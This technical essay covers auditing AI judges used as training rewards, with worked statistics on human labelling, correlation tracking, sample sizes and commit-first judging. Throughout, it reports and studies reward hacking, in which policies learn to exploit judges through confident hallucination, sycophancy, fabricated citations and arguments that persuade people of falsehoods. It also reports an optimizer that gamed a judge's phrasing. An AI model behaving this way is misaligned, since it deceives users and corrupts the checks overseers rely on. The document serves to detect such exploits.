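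A majority vote can make the important errors more common. Suppose 100 responses each contain a false claim, and 20 of them are persuasive. Each rater independently accepts a persuasive response 90% of the time and an ordinary one 10% of the time. On average, a single rater accepts 18 persuasive responses and 8 ordinary ones, while a majority of three accepts about 19 persuasive ones and 2 ordinary ones. The total falls, but more persuasive falsehoods get through, and those are the ones training rewards. Any two raters agree 82% of the time on both kinds of response, so agreement rates can't distinguish persuasive falsehoods from ordinary ones.

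Real raters make some of the same errors. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had crowd workers check 1,918 sentences from Google's Gemini models against the web. Single raters were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote over an average of 5.5 ratings was right 80.6% of the time. If raters erred independently and every sentence were equally hard, a majority vote of five would be right about 90% of the time. Adding raters is therefore a poor substitute for giving each one better evidence.

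### Experts and hidden test items

Even experts' labels can be unreliable. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in long AI-written research reports. Each specialist had published in the field and picked the reports they felt most confident about. Without assistance, they correctly labelled only 60.8% of a hidden set of test claims, even though they knew the work contained such tests and that full pay depended on passing them.

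Hidden test items are the best way to detect errors that raters share, because the correct answers don't depend on a vote among raters. Huang and colleagues made most of theirs by taking a real sentence from a report and inserting an error, such as a misattributed citation or a reversed cause and effect. This is much easier than finding a natural error, since the researchers only have to confirm that their change made the sentence wrong. They also included true claims with a narrow scope and a clear source, and mixed the tests in with the other items, where they made up a quarter of the total. Four-fifths of the test claims contained errors, so the 60.8% mostly reflects errors that specialists missed.

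Planted errors may be easier to spot than errors a policy learns to make. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that reads a model's internal activations. An earlier version had separated good programs from bad ones almost perfectly in a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but the method did little better than guessing on their own policies. A good score on planted items is therefore necessary but not enough to trust the labels, and some hidden items should be natural exploits that somebody has already investigated thoroughly.

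Huang and colleagues then changed how they settled disputes. When an AI fact-checker disagreed with the current label, it had to submit a verdict with evidence. The specialist compared this evidence with the recorded reasons for the label and kept the verdict with the stronger support. After four rounds with increasingly capable fact-checkers, accuracy on the hidden claims reached 90.9%. Some of that rise may come from specialists adopting the verdicts of better models. The procedure has an advantage over voting because each label comes with reasons that a later rater can challenge.

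### Help from search and from AI

Whether an AI assistant improves human labels depends on what it shows the rater. Jain and colleagues built an AI fact-checker and studied the 280 sentences it was least confident about, for which its verdicts were right only 60.5% of the time. They showed different parts of its output to separate groups of raters. Unaided raters were right 69.3% of the time, and those who saw only the fact-checker's search results and quoted evidence were right 73.3% of the time. No other display improved accuracy significantly.

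Raters who saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict reached 86% accuracy when the verdict was right, but when it was wrong, they did significantly worse than raters with no help. Evidence alone raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the fact-checker was right and made no significant difference where it was wrong. As the raters gained practice, their unaided accuracy on the full set rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. By then, evidence no longer helped, and showing the full output with verdicts and confidence made raters less accurate.

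*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) found a similar pattern on hard questions where GPT-5-mini was unsure. Seeing the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, raised raters' accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. The gain was 17.4 points where the model was right and a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. Raters also tended to choose the first suggestion even when the second was correct.

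Searching the web doesn't remove the problem if the rater has already seen an answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025, *Confirmation bias*) had people read long answers from GPT-4 and then research them online. The participants became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. In a separate experiment, reading arguments for both possible answers improved accuracy where the model was wrong, but not overall.

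Raters may also notice an error in an AI judge's assessment but not change their own label. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI judge's assessments of teaching videos, and some of the assessments contained planted errors. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments. But they revised only 21% of their own ratings after seeing a planted error, compared with 17% after seeing a correct assessment.

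This suggests that in an audit, each rater should research the claim and record a label before seeing any model's verdict. The rater can then look at evidence a model has gathered and record a second label, and the auditor keeps both. Raters should never see the judge's score, the other raters' labels, or the training stage the response came from. They also need a rule against asking a chatbot, which may share the judge's blind spots. Wen and colleagues disabled copying in their programming interface for this reason.

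### A labelling sheet

A single question such as "Is this response good?" lets people mix their judgments of truth and tone, and they may like an answer more because it cites something. The sheet below covers each kind of exploit separately. The example entries use two of the answers to the bone question, where the user thought adults have 300 bones. We assume that the auditor also asked the question with the user suggesting 206, and that both policies answered 206.

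| Question for the rater | Sycophantic answer | Answer with the invented citation |
|---|---|---|
| Is each factual claim true? (True, false or could not settle, with evidence) | Adults have 300 bones: false. Newborns have about 300: true. | Adults usually have 206 bones: true. Marlow and Teague counted them: false. |
| Do the facts differ in the answer to a user with another view? (No, only the tone, or yes) | Yes, 300 becomes 206. | No, both answers give 206. |
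| Does each source exist? (Yes, no or could not settle) | No sources | No |
| Does each source support the claim? (Yes, partly, no or no access) | No sources | Not applicable |

Raters can't answer the question about the user's view from one response, so they need to see the paired response too. They also need a "could not settle" option, since a forced choice would lead them to approve responses they couldn't judge. The auditor should report the "could not settle" cases separately instead of counting them as honest.

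The sheet has no question about whether the response is an exploit, because that depends on the judge's score, which the rater must not see. The auditor combines the rater's answers with the judge's score afterwards. If the audit also needs an overall quality rating, different people should give it, because Hosking and colleagues found that raters who had just checked a list of errors gave overall scores that followed that list more closely.

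Checking claims one at a time is slow. Unaided raters in Jain and colleagues' study checked about 25 sentences an hour. At that pace, three raters who each checked four claims in each of 300 responses would need about 143 hours in total, not counting work on the paired responses or the sources.

### Choosing which responses to label

To estimate how common exploits are, the auditor has to label a random sample in which every response has the same chance of selection. Labelling the cases where judges disagree finds exploits faster, but exploits can be much more or less common among those cases than among all responses.

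A mixed sample can serve both purposes if the auditor weights the results. Suppose two judges disagree on 1,000 of 10,000 responses. The auditor labels 100 random responses from the disputed group and finds 30 exploits, then labels 100 from the undisputed group and finds 2. Pooling the labels gives 32 in 200, or 16%. Weighting each group by its real size gives a much lower estimate:

$$0.1 \times 30\% + 0.9 \times 2\% = 4.8\%$$

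More than a third of that estimate comes from the 2 exploits in the undisputed group. With only 100 labels in that group, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 7%, so further labels would be most useful there. Wen and colleagues weighted their results in the same way. They sampled 200 questions on which the two versions of the policy were both right or both wrong and 50 on which only one was right, then reweighted the raters' verdicts to match the full set.

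Prasad and colleagues' check of their model judges shows the limits of a targeted sample. They collected 31 blind human labels, focusing on difficult runs, especially those where the two judges disagreed. After they removed unclear verdicts, 25 runs remained, and each judge matched the human label on 19 (76%). Even with a random sample of that size, the true figure could be anywhere from about 57% to 89%. They therefore treat the result as an audit of disagreements, not an estimate of the judges' accuracy.

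The judges disagreed on only 2 of those 25 runs, or 8%, slightly more than the 6.4% among all runs. Many disputed runs may have been excluded as unclear. On the 23 runs where the judges agreed, their verdict matched the human label 18 times. The other 5 could be human mistakes, but they could also be errors that both judges share, which a kappa of 0.87 would not reveal.

Finding no exploits in a random sample doesn't mean that there are none. If the prevalence is $p$, the chance that 300 random responses contain no exploit is $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest prevalence that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

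$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{300} = 1\%$$

Under the rule of three, if $n$ checks find no exploits, the 95% upper limit on their prevalence is about $3/n$. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 such checks. The limit covers only the kinds of prompts in the sample and the version of the policy that answered them, so it no longer applies once training continues.

The rule also assumes that raters recognize every exploit they see. If they catch only a share $s$, the upper limit on prevalence becomes $3/(ns)$. The experts in *EduPanel* caught 44% of planted errors. At that rate, 300 clean checks would give a limit of about 2.3%, and lowering it to 1% would take about 680 clean checks.

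## Tracking judge scores against human labels during training

Training keeps changing the policy, so human labels soon apply to an outdated version. The judge scores every new version, but a rising score may not mean better responses. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automated optimizer that raised its judge's score from 23.1% to 80.0% by imitating phrasing the judge rewarded, which looked the same as a real improvement from the scores alone.

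Correlation tracking compares judge scores with human scores for the same responses during training and raises an alert when the two diverge. It doesn't check layout, so in principle it can detect exploits that pass a format check.

### How the alarm works

For judge scores $J_i$ and human scores $H_i$ of the same responses, with averages $\bar J$ and $\bar H$, the correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (J_i - \bar J)(H_i - \bar H)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (J_i - \bar J)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (H_i - \bar H)^2}}$$

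The Pearson correlation between the judge's scores and the human scores equals 1 when they rise together in a straight line, and is close to 0 when they are unrelated.

1. At regular intervals, save a copy of the policy, called a checkpoint, and have it answer a sample of prompts.
2. Have the judge and human raters score the responses separately.
3. Use the first few checkpoints for calibration. Measure how far each one's correlation falls below a fixed baseline, and compute the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ of those falls.
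4. After calibration, compute the correlation over a sliding window, which holds the most recent scores and drops the oldest as new ones arrive.
5. Raise an alarm when the fall from the baseline exceeds $\mu + 2s$.

Suppose five calibration checkpoints have correlations of 0.84, 0.86, 0.82, 0.85 and 0.83. With a baseline of 0.84, the mean fall is zero and the standard deviation is about 0.016, so the alarm sounds when the correlation drops below about 0.81. Any other fixed baseline would give the same threshold, because it is always the calibration average minus two standard deviations.

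If the correlation is normally distributed and its true mean and standard deviation are known, a checkpoint where nothing has changed sets off the alarm 2.3% of the time. Estimating both from five checkpoints raises this to about 7%. A longer window makes the correlation less noisy but delays the alarm. In a window of five checkpoints, a sudden change at first affects only a fifth of the scores.

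### The published training runs

Akter and colleagues trained summarization policies using DPO and a fixed judge. With GPT-4 as the judge, the correlation between judge and human scores fell from 0.84 at checkpoint 1 to 0.61 at checkpoint 10. The alarm came at checkpoint 4, after a drop of 0.15 from the baseline. With Llama-3-70B, the correlation fell from 0.79 to 0.58, and the alarm came at checkpoint 3, after a drop of 0.12. Across all conditions, the median alarm came three checkpoints before the policy's win rate in human comparisons fell below 50%.

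However, the paper's protocol could not have produced the alarms at checkpoints 3 and 4, because it reserves checkpoints 1 to 5 for calibration and allows no alarm until checkpoint 6. If these two runs had the median lead, quality declined noticeably at checkpoint 6 or 7, so the first permitted alarm would have given at most one checkpoint of warning. The protocol also specifies a window of 50 checkpoints, but the runs had only ten.

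Calibrating during training is also a problem because the policy may already be learning an exploit. If the correlation falls by the same amount at every checkpoint from the start, the calibration average is too low and the standard deviation too high, and the rule raises no alarm until checkpoint 7, however steep the fall. In Akter and colleagues' experiments on game-playing and robot-control agents, gradual drift similarly accounted for 22% of the missed cases they examined. Calibrating on several batches of responses from the starting policy, before training begins, avoids this problem.

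The number of labels is also a concern. Akter and colleagues report 1,200 labelled pairs of responses over 32 conditions with ten checkpoints each, or fewer than four pairs per checkpoint. That is too few to estimate a correlation with any precision, so if they had no other labels, they must have pooled results from different runs or checkpoints.

### Why old labels are not enough

The protocol requires human labels only during calibration and makes later audits optional. But measuring the correlation at checkpoint 8 requires human scores of responses from that checkpoint. Rerunning a fixed judge on the calibration responses would give nearly the same correlation as before, whatever the policy had learned since. The paper's estimate of 0.1 seconds per checkpoint for correlation tracking can therefore cover only the computation.

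A high correlation at the start does not remove the need for new labels. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, call a score a reasonable proxy if it correlates with true quality on the starting policy's responses. They then prove a lower bound on how much quality must change as the policy moves away from them:

$$\frac{\Delta Q}{s_Q} \;\geq\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta J}{s_J} - \sqrt{(1 - r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

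Here $\Delta Q$ and $\Delta J$ are the changes in average quality and average judge score since the start, $s_Q$ and $s_J$ are the standard deviations on the starting policy's responses, and $\chi^2$ measures how far the policy has moved.

Suppose the original correlation $r$ is 0.84, judge scores follow a normal distribution, and training restricts the policy to the 10% of its original responses that the judge scored highest. The average judge score rises by 1.75 standard deviations and $\chi^2$ is 9, so quality must rise by at least 0.15 standard deviations. With the top 5% instead, the average judge score rises by 2.06 standard deviations and $\chi^2$ is 19. The lower bound on the change in quality is then negative, so quality may fall despite the high correlation and the higher judge score.

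### The test on 450 format-invariant exploits

Akter and colleagues tested whether the tracker catches exploits that their format test misses. They built 150 cases each of confident hallucination (false statements made with confidence), sycophantic agreement and citation fabrication, and three annotators verified them. The table shows each method's recall on these cases and, for comparison, on format exploits. The ensemble is their full system, including the check for invalid reasoning.

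| Exploit | Correlation tracker | EST | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident hallucination | 69.8% | 14.2% | 72.3% |
| Sycophantic agreement | 67.1% | 11.7% | 70.8% |
| Citation fabrication | 71.4% | 18.3% | 74.6% |
| Format exploits | 48.2% | 76.4% | 79.1% |

If these figures hold up, comparing scores with human labels finds far more format-invariant exploits than reformatting responses does. With 150 cases per exploit, each of the tracker's rates is uncertain by about 7 points either way, too little to explain its lead of more than 50 points over EST. But there are several reasons to doubt that the tracker would find about 70% of such exploits in practice.

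The most serious problem is that a correlation describes a set of responses, and the paper doesn't explain how the tracker flags individual ones. It might flag every response in a window where the correlation has fallen, but that would include all the honest ones. It might instead flag responses that the judge scored much higher than people did. People would already have given those responses low scores, so the tracker's recall would depend mostly on how well people recognize the exploit.

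All 450 cases are exploits, so the test can't measure precision. A detector that flagged 70% of all responses at random would do about as well. On the 1,200 ordinary examples, the paper reports 68.1% precision and 70.8% recall for correlation tracking without EST. It gives identical figures for the ensemble with only EST removed, which should still include the check for invalid reasoning, so the tracker's own precision remains unknown. Removing the tracker lowers the ensemble's F1 by 4.2 points according to the paper's text, but by 2.8 according to its table.

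The ensemble adds only 2.5 to 3.7 points to the tracker's recall, or about four to six cases per exploit. Akter and colleagues explain its performance by saying that EST and the tracker tend to miss different cases. If the two missed cases independently, flagging every response that either flagged would catch 74.1% of the hallucinations, 70.9% of the sycophantic responses and 76.6% of the fabricated citations. The ensemble caught slightly fewer in each category. It combines its detectors by a weighted vote, so the comparison isn't exact, but these figures don't show that the two methods complement each other unusually well.

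The percentages also don't correspond to whole numbers of cases. For example, 104 out of 150 is 69.3% and 105 is 70.0%, so no count gives 69.8%. The same is true of all nine figures for the format-invariant exploits. These figures may be averages over several runs, but the paper doesn't say so. According to Akter and colleagues' checklist, the paper also omits the full instructions to annotators, so readers can't tell whether the annotators looked up each fact and citation.

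### When every score rises together

Akter and colleagues argue that an exploit that evades EST must still make judge and human scores diverge, and that the tracker will detect this. The first claim is true by definition, but scores can diverge without any change in their correlation, as an example with only four responses can show.

| Scores | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 | Correlation with human scores | Mean gap |
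|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | | |
| Accurate judge | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 2 points added to every response | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 1.0 | 2 |
| 2 points added to responses 1 and 3 | 7 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 0.6 | 1 |

The mean gap is the average judge score minus the average human score. If the judge overrates every response by 2 points, the correlation stays perfect because the formula subtracts each set's average before comparing the two sets of scores. The correlation falls to 0.6 if the judge overrates only two responses, even though the total error is half as large.

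The same thing can happen as an exploit spreads. Suppose the judge is accurate except that it adds $d$ points to a share $p$ of responses, and the exploit is equally common among good and bad responses. If the human scores have variance $v$, then

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{v}{v + d^2 p(1-p)}}, \qquad \text{mean gap} = dp$$

With $d = 2$ and $v = 1.25$, the variance of the four human scores above, this gives the following values.

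| Share of responses with the exploit | Correlation | Mean gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.88 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 0.88 | 1.8 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 2.0 |

The correlation between judge scores and human labels is lowest when half the responses contain the exploit, and it rises again as the exploit spreads to the rest. An auditor who rarely labels responses could miss the dip and find a perfect correlation both before and after it. A sliding window helps while it contains both old scores and newly inflated ones, because the mixture lowers the correlation. It stops helping once all the scores in it are inflated.

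Real judges also agree on order while differing in how high they score. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) used two judges, from the Qwen and Gemini model families, to score 2,070 runs by AI agents. On one five-point measure, the judges' average scores for each agent set-up correlated at 0.98, but the Gemini judge's mean score was 0.134 points lower.

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) compared a judge with three human annotators, who rated the harmfulness of 150 responses. The judge's rank correlation with the annotators was 0.831, slightly above the 0.822 among the annotators. But the judge rated some groups of responses as less harmful than the annotators did, so the paper uses it to track relative changes during training, not absolute levels of harm. This is reasonable as long as the judge's leniency stays constant, but that leniency will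 change if the policy learns which kinds of responses the judge rates too leniently.

An auditor should track the mean gap between judge and human scores alongside their correlation. Both sets of scores must be on the same scale, and the gap should be compared with its starting value, since some judges are generous from the outset. An exploit that raises judge scores without improving quality will widen the gap. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar divergence, in which the training judge's scores rose while a stronger judge's scores for the same policies fell.

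The mean gap between judge and human scores is zero if the judge overrates exploits and underrates honest responses by the same total amount, though the correlation may still fall. Neither measure reveals an exploit that also fools the human raters. In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, training the model made people more likely to approve its wrong answers, which would keep human scores close to the judge's as both became less accurate.

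### When the correlation falls without an exploit

The correlation between judge scores and human labels also depends on how much the responses vary in quality. Two good answers are much harder to rank than a good answer and a terrible one, so the correlation can fall because the policy has improved and no longer produces terrible answers.

Suppose the judge's score is the human score plus a random error, and the two scores have a correlation of 0.84. If the spread of human scores halves while the judge's errors stay the same size, the correlation falls to 0.61. Akter and colleagues report the same fall for GPT-4. Their policy probably did get worse, because the human win rate also declined, but the correlations alone don't show this. They could have come from a policy that had only become more consistent.

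*The Progress Illusion* (Xu, Gaur and colleagues, 2025) compared model rankings on AlpacaEval, which uses a language-model judge, with rankings from human votes. The rank correlation was 0.869 over all models but only 0.196 for pairs of models within two points of each other on AlpacaEval. *Large Language Models are Not Yet Human-Level Evaluators for Abstractive Summarization* (2023) found that ChatGPT agreed less with people when it judged summaries from better systems. Checkpoints from a single training run are usually more alike than the models on a public leaderboard, so a leaderboard correlation can overstate how reliable a judge will be during training.

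In *Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a health-coaching model on a judge's preferences between pairs of replies. A trained practitioner then compared 20 pairs from each of four stages of training without seeing the judge's choices, and agreed with the judge on 18 pairs at the third iteration, 16 at the sixth, 13 at the ninth and 15 at the twelfth. Long and colleagues suggest that agreement fell because early pairs often contained one clear mistake, while later pairs differed only in subtle ways.

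That is plausible, but the true agreement rate may not have fallen at all. If it had stayed constant, a difference as large as that between 18 and 13 would arise by chance about 13% of the time. Also, if small differences in quality caused the disagreements, as they suggest, the practitioner should have agreed more often on pairs with a large gap in the judge's scores. But agreement was 31 out of 40 both for the pairs with the largest gaps and for the rest.

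To tell these cases apart, the auditor can check whether the spread of human scores has narrowed and whether their average has fallen. Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking as a drop in average true quality when a policy is trained on a reasonable proxy, compared with the policy it started from, regardless of any change in the correlation. This definition misses exploits that leave quality unchanged, which an auditor may also want to catch. A better signal for those is a rising judge score with a flat human average.

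### How many labels to collect

Small samples make correlations look more precise than they are. A standard method for calculating the uncertainty is Fisher's transformation, which converts $r$ into a quantity with a nearly normal distribution:

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

For a measured correlation of 0.84 from 50 labelled responses, $z$ is 1.22 with a standard error of 0.146. Going 1.96 standard errors either way and converting back to a correlation gives a 95% interval of about 0.73 to 0.91. The table shows the interval for other sample sizes.

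| Labelled responses | 95% interval around 0.84 |
|---|---|
| 4 | −0.63 to 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.63 to 0.93 |
| 50 | 0.73 to 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.77 to 0.89 |
| 400 | 0.81 to 0.87 |

If the protocol's 100 calibration labels were divided evenly over the five checkpoints, each checkpoint would have 20. With 20 labels, a correlation near 0.84 has a standard deviation of about 0.07 from sampling error alone. Two standard deviations would be 0.14, close to the drops of 0.15 and 0.12 that triggered the published alarms.

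Published checks of judges often use samples of about this size. *MirrorBench* (2026) used 50 to 100 labelled conversations per condition. *C-World* (2026) used 40 queries. Its three judges had average rank correlations of 0.759, 0.733 and 0.688 with human rankings, compared with 0.773 between humans, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped substantially. Such samples can show that a judge broadly agrees with people, but they can't reliably detect a modest decline in agreement.

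Comparing two checkpoints takes more labels, because both correlations are uncertain. An auditor needs about 116 labels at each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in correlation from 0.84 to 0.69 at the 5% significance level. Detecting a fall to 0.79 takes about 700. At the pace of Jain and colleagues' unaided raters, three people checking four claims in each of 116 responses would need about 56 hours per checkpoint. Most teams would have to label only a few checkpoints, or use quicker ratings that miss more errors.

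Detecting an exploit from the mean gap takes fewer labels when the exploit is widespread. If the differences between judge and human scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, 50 labels measure the mean gap to within about 0.28 points, which is more than enough to detect a 2-point offset. But a rare exploit that appears in 5% of responses and gains 3 points each time moves the mean gap by only 0.15 points. Detecting that change with 80% probability takes about 500 labels, even when the starting gap is known exactly.

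Auditors should also keep the tracking labels separate from any used to improve the judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes developers who tuned a judge on ten labelled cases, and it learned to match those ten instead of human judgment in general. The correlation between its scores and the human labels would have gone up if measured on the same cases.

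## Catching confident falsehoods with an independent answer

Human labels become less useful once a policy has learned to persuade both people and the judge. If a question has a checkable answer, the auditor can skip the raters and check each response against an independent source, such as a published solution to an arithmetic problem or a set of tests for a program.

### Auditing with a hidden anchor

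Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, calls such an independent answer a hidden anchor. Neither the judge nor the policy has access to it, and it does not affect the reward. The auditor uses it only to count how many of the responses the judge accepted are correct.

The main result of the audit is the judge-truth gap, which is the share of responses the judge accepts minus the share that are correct. Let $a$ be the policy's accuracy, $f$ the judge's false-positive rate (the share of wrong answers it accepts) and $m$ its false-negative rate (the share of right answers it rejects). The judge then accepts a share

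$$p = a(1-m) + (1-a)f$$

of all responses, and subtracting the accuracy gives

$$p - a = (1-a)f - a\,m$$

The first term counts wrong answers that the judge accepted, and the second counts right answers that it rejected. The two can cancel. If the policy is right 80% of the time, a judge that accepts 40% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones has a gap of zero. An auditor should therefore report $f$ and $m$ along with the gap.

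Zhou applied the audit to self-play, in which one model both writes the answers and judges them. The model, Qwen3-4B, wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions from GSM8K, then scored them without a reference answer. Zhou then used DPO to train it to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. Each run had two such iterations, and Zhou audited the results on 1,319 separate test questions.

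Over three runs, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. The final gap was 0.74, but not all of it came from training. Before training the judge already accepted 65.1% of wrong answers and rejected only 3.6% of right ones, so the gap started at

$$0.791 \times 0.651 - 0.209 \times 0.036 \approx 0.51$$

and training added about 0.23. The wrong answers that the judge accepted after training were shorter on average than those it had accepted before. They were also well structured, with mistakes in the arithmetic, so a length limit or a count of headings would not have caught them.

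As a control, Zhou repeated the training with exact match with the correct answer as the reward. The gap then moved by less than 0.01 and accuracy rose by about 3 points, so the inflation came from the judge's scores and not from DPO itself. In a replication with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, three of five runs showed the same inflation, so a single run without inflation is weak evidence that a training set-up is safe.

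### Why the gap was so large

Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by turning off the policy's reasoning and asking for a short structured answer, so there were many wrong answers for the judge to accept. Qwen3-4B solves 93% of the same problems when it can work through them. The gap was small in settings where the policy was usually right.

| Setting | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
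|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, reasoning suppressed | 20.9% | 0.791 | 0.735 | 90.6% |
| GSM-Plus (altered GSM8K problems), reasoning allowed | 83.6% | 0.164 | 0.086 | 54.0% |
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) | 89.3% | 0.107 | −0.041 | Not reported |

The gap can't exceed one minus the accuracy, because a judge can't accept more than 100% of responses. Zhou calls this bound falsifiable, but it is true by arithmetic. The informative result is how close the gap came to the limit when accuracy was low.

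The GSM-Plus row also shows why the gap can mislead. The judge accepted more than half of the wrong answers, but the gap was only 0.086. If the same policy moved to harder questions and its accuracy fell to 30%, the gap could reach 0.38 at the same false-positive rate. Policies are most exposed to this problem on questions near the limit of their ability, which are often the ones developers most want to train on.

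### Making the judge answer first

Zhou's ordinary prompt already told the judge to work out the answer for itself, and a stricter version also told it to reject the response when unsure. Commit-first judging changes the procedure rather than the instructions.

1. The judge receives the question and must write its own answer in a fixed form, such as a line that begins "My answer:".
2. A program extracts that answer.
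3. The judge's verdict is "accept" only if its own answer matches the response's final answer.

The table compares these methods on wrong answers from the policy after self-play.

| Method | Wrong answers accepted | Test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judge | 90.6% | 1,319 |
| Instruction to recompute | 71.9% | 128 |
| Judges from three model families, all of which must accept | 55% | 1,319 |
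| Commit-first, response visible | 1.2% | 128 |
| Judge solves the question without seeing the response | 1.0% | 1,319 |

The 55% comes from the most favourable of three runs, which averaged 65%. The commit-first figure comes from about one acceptance among roughly 90 wrong answers, so the true rate could be as high as 6%. The figure in the last row is more precise because it covers more than a thousand wrong answers.

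Commit-first judging can also supply the training reward. Zhou repeated self-play with a judge that solved each question without seeing the response, and over three runs the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The new reward stopped the scores from inflating, but the policy's accuracy on arithmetic stayed roughly flat.

The method can take little compute if the judge solves the question before seeing any response and reuses its answer for every response to that question. Grading 16 responses then takes one solution and 16 comparisons. But the method checks only the final answer, so, like a reference answer, it would miss the invented census in the bone example.

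### The independence bound

Suppose the judge reaches its answer without any influence from the response and accepts only an exact match. To accept a wrong response, it must make the same mistake on its own, so it must at least be wrong. If $s$ is the judge's accuracy on the questions that the policy got wrong, then

$$f \leq 1 - s$$

With $s = 0.93$, the judge can accept at most 7% of wrong answers. The measured rate was nearer 1% because two models that both get a sum wrong seldom arrive at the same number. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so every mistake by the judge matches the wrong answer it is checking, and $f$ equals $1 - s$.

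The bound holds if the response doesn't influence the judge's own answer, even when the judge can see the response. Zhou's commit-first judge could see it throughout and still accepted almost no wrong answers. Hiding the response guarantees that it has no influence, whereas asking the judge to answer first only makes influence less likely, since a language model can draw on everything in its prompt when it writes its answer.

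Other text in the prompt can sway a judge too. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), random scores presented in the prompt as earlier evaluations shifted the verdicts of seven of eight judges. On one task with GPT-4.1, asking for step-by-step reasoning increased the shift by 48%, and a warning increased it by 7%.

Zhou also uses the bound to test whether the response influenced the judge. The judge with the recompute instruction accepted 71.9% of wrong answers, far above the 7% limit, so Zhou concludes that the response must have influenced it. The token limits make this conclusion less certain. The ordinary judge could write at most 256 tokens, while the solver in the Gemma replication could reason at length and had 2,048. If the recompute judge worked under the short limit, its own accuracy may have been far below 93%, and the bound would then allow a much higher false-positive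 rate. Some of the improvement from committing first may come from having enough tokens to do the calculation.

A test on programming problems supports the same conclusion. A small Qwen model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems, and judges selected among them. The ordinary judge had 12,288 tokens and the committing judge had 24,576. With Qwen3-8B as the judge, committing first cut the gap for the selected programs from 0.378 to 0.227, a clear improvement, though much smaller than on arithmetic. With the 1.7B model as the judge, the gap rose from 0.588 to 0.637 because most of that judge's own solutions were wrong.

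### When the judge's own answer is wrong

Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, makes that weakness the main objection to the method. To check whether developers use the method, Gozel first examined the default judge configurations in eight widely used evaluation frameworks. Of the 24 configurations that grade tasks with a definite answer, none has the judge commit to its own answer first. Nine tell the judge to reason step by step with the response already visible, and a shared typing error shows that all nine derive from one prompt. Thirteen give the judge a reference answer to compare the response with, so the omission matters less there, although the judge can still misjudge the comparison.

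Gozel then ran an ordinary search for high-scoring code. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote eight programs per round for twelve rounds, or 96 in all, and the two best of each round seeded the next. Half of each program's score came from tests the search could see, and half from Claude Opus 4.8, which judged the code through one of the shipped configurations. Hidden tests measured whether the programs worked. Gozel counted a program as misjudged if it scored at least 0.8 out of 1 but failed the hidden tests.

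One task was to merge overlapping or touching intervals. The search ended with code that also merges intervals with a gap between them, so that (1, 2) and (3, 4) become (1, 4). The judge found the responsible line, described what it did and cited it as a reason for full marks. The visible tests missed the fault because they contained no case where the correct and faulty programs give different outputs.

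| Task | Misjudged out of 96, shipped judge (two runs) | Misjudged out of 96, commit-first (two runs) | Judge's own solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval merging | 90 and 93 | 0 and 0 | Right |
| Duration parsing | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 | Wrong |

Commit-first judging removed the problem completely on interval merging but made results worse on duration parsing, where a program converts text into a length of time. The judge's own parser accepted badly formed text that it should have rejected, so programs with the same fault matched it and scored well. With the shipped judge, both runs recovered by the last round and produced fully correct programs. With commit-first judging, one run ended with programs that passed 95.8% of the hidden checks on average. The other ended at 66.7%, the same pass rate as the judge's own solution, while the judge gave those programs an average score of 0.99.

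This result doesn't contradict the independence bound. If the judge gets the task wrong, $s$ is zero and the bound allows it to accept every wrong answer. Zhou's arithmetic experiment used a judge that could solve nearly all the questions. Gozel's used one that couldn't, and also shows that a search can settle on the judge's particular mistake. That exact match happened in only one run of one task, so it may not be common. On the other two of Gozel's four tasks, Sonnet wrote correct programs from the first round and nothing went wrong under either method. Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators, but has published the tests and run records, so others can recheck the counts.

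### Testing the judge beforehand

Gozel proposes a cheap check in which the judge solves the tasks itself and its solutions are graded with tests it has never seen. Three attempts at each of the four tasks cost about 15 pence for Opus and 3 pence for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Neither model solved duration parsing in any of its attempts. Haiku solved interval merging in all three attempts, and Opus in only one. Haiku was also much harder to fool on that task under the shipped configuration, where it misjudged 4 of 96 programs. A judge's size or price is therefore a poor guide to whether it can grade a particular task.

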